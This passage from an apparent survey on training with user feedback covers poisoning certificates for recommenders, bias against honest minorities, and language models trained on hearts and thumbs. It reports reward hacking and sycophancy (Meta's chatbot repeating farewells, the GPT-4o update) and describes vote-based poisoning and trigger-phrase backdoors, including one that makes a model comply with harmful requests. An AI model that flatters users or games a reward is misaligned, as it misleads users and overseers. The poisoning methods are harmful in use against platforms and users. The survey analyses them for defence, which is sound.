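where $z$ is the adversary's entry. To see why, add up the expression in braces over many updates. Each $V(\theta')$ cancels the $-V(\theta)$ of the next step, so the $V$ terms contribute almost nothing to the average, and only the harm remains. An average can't exceed the largest value of what it averages.

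A click-rate estimate gives a simple example. Suppose a site replaces its estimate $\theta$ with $(1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha z$ after each impression, where $z$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The true rate is 10%, the adversary controls 5% of impressions, and the harm is the estimate itself. With $V(\theta)=\theta/\alpha$, the terms in $\theta$ cancel and the expression becomes

$$0.95\times0.10+0.05\,z.$$

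This average is at most 14.5%. An injector who clicks every time achieves the same average, so an injector gains nothing here by watching the estimate and reacting to it.

For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues search for a good $V$ among quadratic functions, a problem that standard software can solve. They then choose the learning rate and regularization strength by minimising the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certificate. Regularization helps because it limits the length of the parameter vector, which can reach 333 at the weakest strength they tried (0.003) but only 17 at the strongest (0.06). A shorter vector limits how wrong the model can be, but also reduces its confidence when it is right.

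Bose and colleagues ran tests on pairs of image categories, with the adversary controlling 1% to 5% of the data, and tuned these settings on other pairs. They also ran three attacks, two guided by gradients and one that reversed labels. The losses from these attacks always stayed below the certificates, so the loss from the most damaging possible attack must lie between the losses they observed and the certificates.

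They also applied the method to a reward model trained on HelpSteer, an open dataset of answers that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A fixed language model converted each prompt and answer into numbers, and a linear model learned to predict the ratings from them. Both the attacks and the certificates showed that badly chosen settings left this reward model vulnerable, while better settings produced lower certificates.

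This is useful evidence that an engineer can choose safer settings before an attack happens, but only for small models. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The certificate also covers only the long-run average and assumes the adversary can't choose which updates to control, so it gives no guarantee against a burst of fake feedback in a new item's first hours, when such feedback usually does the most harm.

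### Choosing a budget

Trim-K requires an assumed maximum number of reversed labels, filters require an assumed maximum share of fakes, and certificates require an assumed probability that an entry is fake. The guarantee no longer applies if the true value exceeds the assumed one, but setting the assumed value too high makes the method discard or distort more honest data than necessary. Limits on activity per account and identity checks help keep the true value small.

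This choice is hard to make from the data. Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack at 20% of labels and varied $K$ from 0% to 32%. A larger $K$ generally made the model worse without the penalty, but the largest $K$ was often the best with it. They picked the best value by comparing each model with one trained on clean labels, which a real platform wouldn't have. Even then, the chosen $K$ was at or above the true 20% in only 15 of 36 cases, so it was often too low for the guarantee to hold.

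### Honest minorities

A method that can discard 5% of users without knowing which ones are attackers may discard that many honest users. Suppose nobody is attacking a film site, but 5% of its users love silent films and have vectors eight standard deviations from the centre. Their data look exactly like the injected vectors in the filtering example, so the filter removes them all.

If these fans and everyone else had rated a silent film well, its averaged vector in the simplified recommender would have a length of 0.4 in the fans' direction, so the film would score $0.4\times8=3.2$ for each fan. After filtering, it scores about zero. The people who most wanted the film no longer get it as a recommendation, and the average user notices no change.

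Better filtering can't solve this. The log is identical whether the 5% are fake or real, so a method that removes them when they are fake must also remove them when they are real. The filter's guarantee assumes that deleting a small share of the honest data barely changes the average. When the silent-film fans are real, deleting them shifts the average by 0.4, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

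Trim-K has a different bias, because it removes pairs whose two answers are very different, regardless of who judged them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs concern a disputed topic on which answers differ sharply, and 400 of those are among the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs. Trim-K would then discard 80% of the judgements on that topic and about 6% of all the others.

Adversarial training keeps every user in the data, and VAT applies smaller perturbations to users the model fits poorly. This probably reduces distortion for people with unusual tastes, but it also protects them less.

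Direct evidence on minorities is scarce. In PamaCF's experiments, two fake-account detectors also misclassified some genuine users. With no attack, one of them, GraphRfi, reduced the share of held-out items that appeared in users' top 20 recommendations from 11.4% to 10.4% on Gowalla, but made almost no difference on MIND. The experiments didn't record which genuine users were misclassified, and average accuracy could hide a large loss for a small group.

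Filtering each community separately would stop the majority from defining what is normal, but it would also make small communities easier to attack. On a site with a million users, 2,500 fake accounts are about 0.25% of accounts. If they all pose as members of a community with 5,000 real members, they make up a third of it.

A random sample of users known to be real can show whether an unusual cluster of accounts is fake, if the cluster is large enough. When the cluster makes up 5% of a site's accounts, a sample of 1,000 real users should include about 50 people like them if the accounts are real, and almost none if they are fake. When it makes up 0.1%, the expected number is only one, and more than a third of such samples would include nobody like them even if every account were real.

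## Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot users rate replies with a thumb or a heart, keep talking or leave, and write messages such as "that's wrong, try again". Developers turn these reactions into behavioural labels, which can be accidental, biased or fabricated, just as clicks can. Unlike a recommender, which only picks items from a catalogue, a language model writes its own replies, so training can push it towards replies that nobody has ever rated.

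### From a reaction to a reward

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a model on these hearts:

1. Label each reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of replies received one.
2. Build a dataset of a million replies in which 10% have a heart.
3. Train a smaller language model to predict the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation.
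4. Have the main model write four replies to a prompt, select one by its score, and train the model on it. Repeat for about 10,000 steps.

Raising the share of replies with a heart from 0.1% to 10% makes each heart count about 111 times as much relative to a reply without one. Without this change, the predictor could do well by always predicting "no heart". A fabricated heart is weighted up by the same factor. Replies without a heart carry little information, presumably because most people never react to anything.

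Meta chose hearts partly because they were correlated with user retention. New users whose share of replies marked with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

Whether a user keeps talking can also serve as a label. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of its predictors estimates the chance that the user will write again within ten minutes.

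Follow-up messages contain more information than a heart reaction, but they must be interpreted. *WildReward* (2026) grades the user's next message on a rubric. An excited question that builds on the reply counts as positive, "Okay, next question" is neutral, and the top grade requires explicit satisfaction. If the message is unclear, the grader may judge the reply directly and mark it up or down, in which case the label records the grader's opinion instead of the user's.

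### Good predictors and poor targets

A predictor of hearts can be an excellent way to compare models. Han and colleagues used one to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

They then trained the chatbot to raise the score. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the heart predictor had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests, the two versions trained on hearts received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0. Their tone became bubblier, and their helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began to repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the predictor had probably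 learned to associate hearts with farewells.

This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without the improvement that the score should measure. Nie and colleagues met the same problem with thumbs. In a small study, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation both tracked their main reward model, which they had trained on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. But they concluded that the predictors were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, because of several biases:

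- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative votes differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation.
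- The predictor reacts to the user's mood in earlier messages instead of the quality of the latest reply.

These biases do little harm when the predictor compares models that write similarly, because they affect all the models' scores about equally, but they matter once a model is trained to maximise the predictor's score.

The twelfth version of Meta's character model improved its reward-model score on user conversations without increasing engagement. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on those conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. In a week-long test with real users, a measure of how many people engaged barely changed, and a measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to a reward model in general, so this failure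 isn't evidence about thumbs feedback alone.

They now use the thumbs-up and continuation predictors only as extra scores in rejection sampling. For each prompt, a model writes several new replies, and the best one joins the next training set if its score is high enough. The predictors therefore only affect the selection among replies that an existing model already writes. This does not fully prevent reward hacking, which still appeared when Han and colleagues picked from four replies at a time and repeated the process thousands of times.

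### Sycophancy without an injector

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that these votes can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

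This can happen even if no vote is false. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. Training then favours the flattering reply if the thumbs reward has more than half the weight of the main one. This noise is systematic, like clicks that a result gets because it is high on the page, so collecting more votes doesn't help.

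OpenAI's live test before the release had much the same bias as the training. It tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users in the test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, said that this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs ratings, and that including such data at all was risky.

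The episode is good evidence that honest user feedback can contribute to a bad model update. It shows less clearly how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

Politeness can cause a similar bias. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small language models that worked on shopping tasks by day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. A second model judged each attempt by reading only the simulated user's reaction. One version of this judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models that relied on this version performed close to one trained on the true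 outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged themselves.

Even a judge that interprets users' reactions correctly can't determine from them whether an assistant succeeded if the users don't know. In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions accurately, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Because the test used simulated users and very small models, the percentages may not carry over to commercial chatbots, but real users often can't check an answer either.

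### Upvotes for a false answer

Outsiders usually can't write the replies a platform trains on, because the model writes them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether votes alone could plant a false claim in a model. In their attack, an ordinary user gets the model to produce a false answer, upvotes it, and downvotes the correct one. The platform later trains on these votes along with everyone else's.

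They used models with 7 billion parameters and reported results mainly for one of them, Zephyr-7B-beta. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a general preference dataset. Most of the training used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only single replies marked good or bad. Let $f$ be $+1$ for an upvote and $-1$ for a downvote, and let $r$ be the logarithm of how much likelier the reply has become since training began. KTO minimises the average of

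$$1-\sigma\bigl(f\beta(r-z_0)\bigr),$$

where $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall. An upvote therefore makes the reply more likely and a downvote makes it less likely.

When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about a made-up creature, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the form of the attack. The table compares these multiple-choice results with the share of open-ended answers that contained the planted content.

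| Planted content | Training method | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up creature | KTO | 51% to 65% | Mostly unchanged |
| False financial news | KTO | 81% | Mostly unchanged |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Made-up creature | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice figures overstate what most users would see. The model's choice between two statements depends only on which one it gives the higher probability, even if it would hardly ever write either. If the false statement has a 0.2% probability as a reply and the true one 0.1%, the model would choose the false statement when forced to pick, but write it only once in 500 answers.

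For the made-up creature and the false news, open-ended answers did not change even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 5,000 fabricated examples out of 10,000, 16% of open-ended answers contained the planted content. Insecure code was the exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing tendency is easier than overriding what it knows.

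They also describe the effect under DPO as comparable to that under KTO, but their numbers don't support this. It is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the original model, but either way it is far below 51%. The attack clearly works on some combinations of model, method and target, but it is uncertain whether it works on others.

A stronger attacker, who could write false answers directly into the training set, changed 93% of open-ended answers with the same share of examples. Preference training can therefore change what a model states as fact. Ordinary users are limited by having to work through prompts and votes.

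General ability hardly changed in any of these tests. Zephyr, for example, kept scoring around 60% on a short version of a standard knowledge test. A developer who checked only overall quality would miss the attack, just as overall accuracy reveals little about an attack on a recommender.

### The number of bad examples and their share

Fabricated user feedback can change a model's behaviour even when it makes up a small share of the training data. Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and fabricated examples in the fake-news test. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time with no fabricated examples, and 73% of the time when an attacker supplied 100 alongside 10,000 clean ones, or about 1% of the data.

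Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

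They also fine-tuned a finished model so that a trigger phrase would make it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples the attack needed.

Hillel and colleagues offer an explanation. Fabricated examples all push the model in one direction, while clean examples on other topics push in unrelated directions and so can't cancel them. While the changes to the model are small, the total push towards the false claim is roughly

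$$m\,a-h\,b+\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j.$$

Here $m$ is the number of fabricated examples and $a$ is the push from each. The $h$ genuine examples on the same question each push in the opposite direction by $b$, and the $N$ examples on other topics have small side effects $c_j$.

Suppose an attacker adds $m=100$ fabricated examples, each pushing the model toward a false claim by $a=1$, and no honest user has asked the question. If 10,000 other examples each have a side effect of 0.01 in a random direction, their sum is typically about 1, which barely changes the attacker's total push of 100. The outcome then depends on the number of fabricated examples, however large the log is. But if each side effect is 0.01 against the false claim, the sum is $-100$ and cancels the attack. General training in careful answers might have this effect, so the explanation depends on the clean examples being unrelated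 to the claim on average.

The share matters when honest examples contradict the fabricated ones. If $h$ grows with the log, $m$ has to grow too. This fits a theoretical result by Nika and others, which Yang and colleagues cite. It says that an attacker who injects preference pairs to steer a model's behaviour as a whole needs a number of fabricated pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset, presumably because honest pairs on every topic work against the change.

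Kongsilp's shopping models also fit this pattern. Across 97 simulated two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples predicted a model's final performance (rank correlation $-0.81$) better than the number of examples did. Successes and failures came from the same kind of task, so the good examples could offset the bad ones.

Souly and colleagues studied an unusually favourable case for the attacker. Their attack used a secret trigger phrase that doesn't occur in clean data, so no honest example contradicts what the attacker teaches about it. They also didn't test preference votes. Neither they nor Hillel and colleagues measured how many honest examples on the same question would undo an attack, the number a platform most needs to know.

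### Rare topics

Rarely asked questions, like rarely seen items, get little honest feedback, which makes them easier to manipulate. If answers about an obscure product have 50 honest votes, 100 fabricated votes outnumber them, however large the whole log is.

A language model has a much richer prior than the one a site gives a new item in a recommender, because the model was trained on text before anyone voted on its answers. This probably explains why most open-ended answers in Hillel and colleagues' tests didn't change. The prior is likely to be weakest for recent events, small companies and little-known people. Before any attack, the model chose the false financial news much more often than the false claim about a made-up creature.

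Rare topics are harder to monitor than rare items. An item has an ID, so a site can count its clicks and notice that most of them came from new accounts. Topics have no IDs, so the developer would have to group differently worded questions by meaning before counting the votes on each group, and an attacker who varies the wording could make the groups unreliable.

Because a language model uses the same parameters for many topics, honest votes on related questions may protect a rare topic, just as ratings of similar videos can support a new one. The effects of fabricated votes may also spread. In the insecure-code experiment, the model learned a habit that appeared in its solutions to open-ended coding tasks as well as in its choices between two given answers.

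### What user feedback adds

Developers have good reasons to use feedback despite these risks. The user may know whether the code ran, what the question meant and which part of the answer was useless. To test how much this knowledge adds, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had language models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. A stronger model then checked whether each revision had fixed the problem.

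One test used deliberately introduced errors, such as swapped cause and effect. Feedback raised a large model's correction rate from 86% to 96% and a small model's from 43% to 78%. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

The results for real complaints should be treated with some caution. The checker judged whether the revision had addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Its verdicts also agreed only weakly with those of human annotators on this data, though they agreed well on the introduced errors. And the models revised their answers on the spot, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trains on the feedback.

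The evidence on training with user feedback is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that more than half of users' messages later in a conversation contained feedback, most of it negative. In fully labelled conversations, their automatic detector caught 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on feedback in several ways. One method encouraged replies that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised. It left Vicuna roughly unchanged on a set of short questions and made it worse on a harder set, but it improved Mistral on most tests. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies and trained on the results. On data from everyday conversations, training on rewrites that used the content of the complaint led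 to better results on the short questions than training on rewrites from scratch, but much worse results on the harder ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that studies like this underrate feedback because they use language models as judges. They looked at real complaints where a revision that used the feedback fixed the problem and one that didn't use it failed to. Given both revisions, a strong judge preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. This serious flaw in the usual tests could explain some of the poor results, although nobody has yet rerun the training experiments with a better measure.

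Feedback can also be sincere but wrong for other users. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, a model that trains on the complaint may start giving vegan recipes to people who don't want them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real feedback and found that only 48% of it should apply to all users who ask the same question. Training on praise can also cause problems, because Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

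Ordinary disagreement between people seems less harmful to training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies and tested reward models on the pairs where all three agreed. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0% for a model trained on one randomly chosen opinion per pair, and to 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous pairs. The improvement almost disappeared when they tested on single opinions instead. Random disagreement mostly obscured the improvement in testing rather than limiting it in training, as expected of errors that average out.

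Complaints about a specific fault therefore seem to be the most valuable feedback, provided someone checks whether the fault is real and whether it matters to other users. Thumbs and hearts are better for comparing models than for training them directly.

### Safeguards in use and on paper

Most safeguards that developers have documented address bias in honest feedback. Han and colleagues tried to filter out heart reactions given to unsafe answers, but this helped only slightly. They left adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions of the model trained on hearts.

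Nie and colleagues go further. They take the main reward from annotators' choices and use user signals only to help rank candidate replies. After the twelfth version failed, they set a 65% limit on how often the reward model may prefer a new version to the old one, with 60% as the ideal. They also treat a large gap between user and internal conversations as a warning. They let no character supply more than 3% of the training conversations, however popular it is.

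OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when live tests look good.

Some of these measures would also hinder an injector. Meta's character system removes prompts that are very similar in meaning, which would thin out hundreds of near-identical fabricated ones. The replies it scores are new ones written by its models, so a fabricated upvote affects training only through the thumbs predictor. Hillel and colleagues trained directly on the votes, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on a system like Meta's. The limit on reward-model preferences, however, would do little against one false claim on a rare topic, because few test prompts would involve it.

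Most defences designed specifically against fabricated votes are still proposals. Hillel and colleagues call for auditing and cleaning feedback data. They note that commercial services may have private safeguards that outsiders can't test. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering data before training and searching the finished model for backdoors. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they don't know how reliably this works. Corrections such as rDPO can strengthen the effect of targeted flips, and Trim-K has been tried only on small, simplified models.

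A limit on votes per account would be simple to add and would force an attacker to use more accounts. The standard attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used 200 fabricated examples, so a limit of five examples per account in each training round would require 40 accounts instead of one. As with votes on a public leaderboard, this is an obstacle only if accounts are hard to create. The limit would also discard honest feedback from the most active users, who may be the most likely to explain what went wrong.
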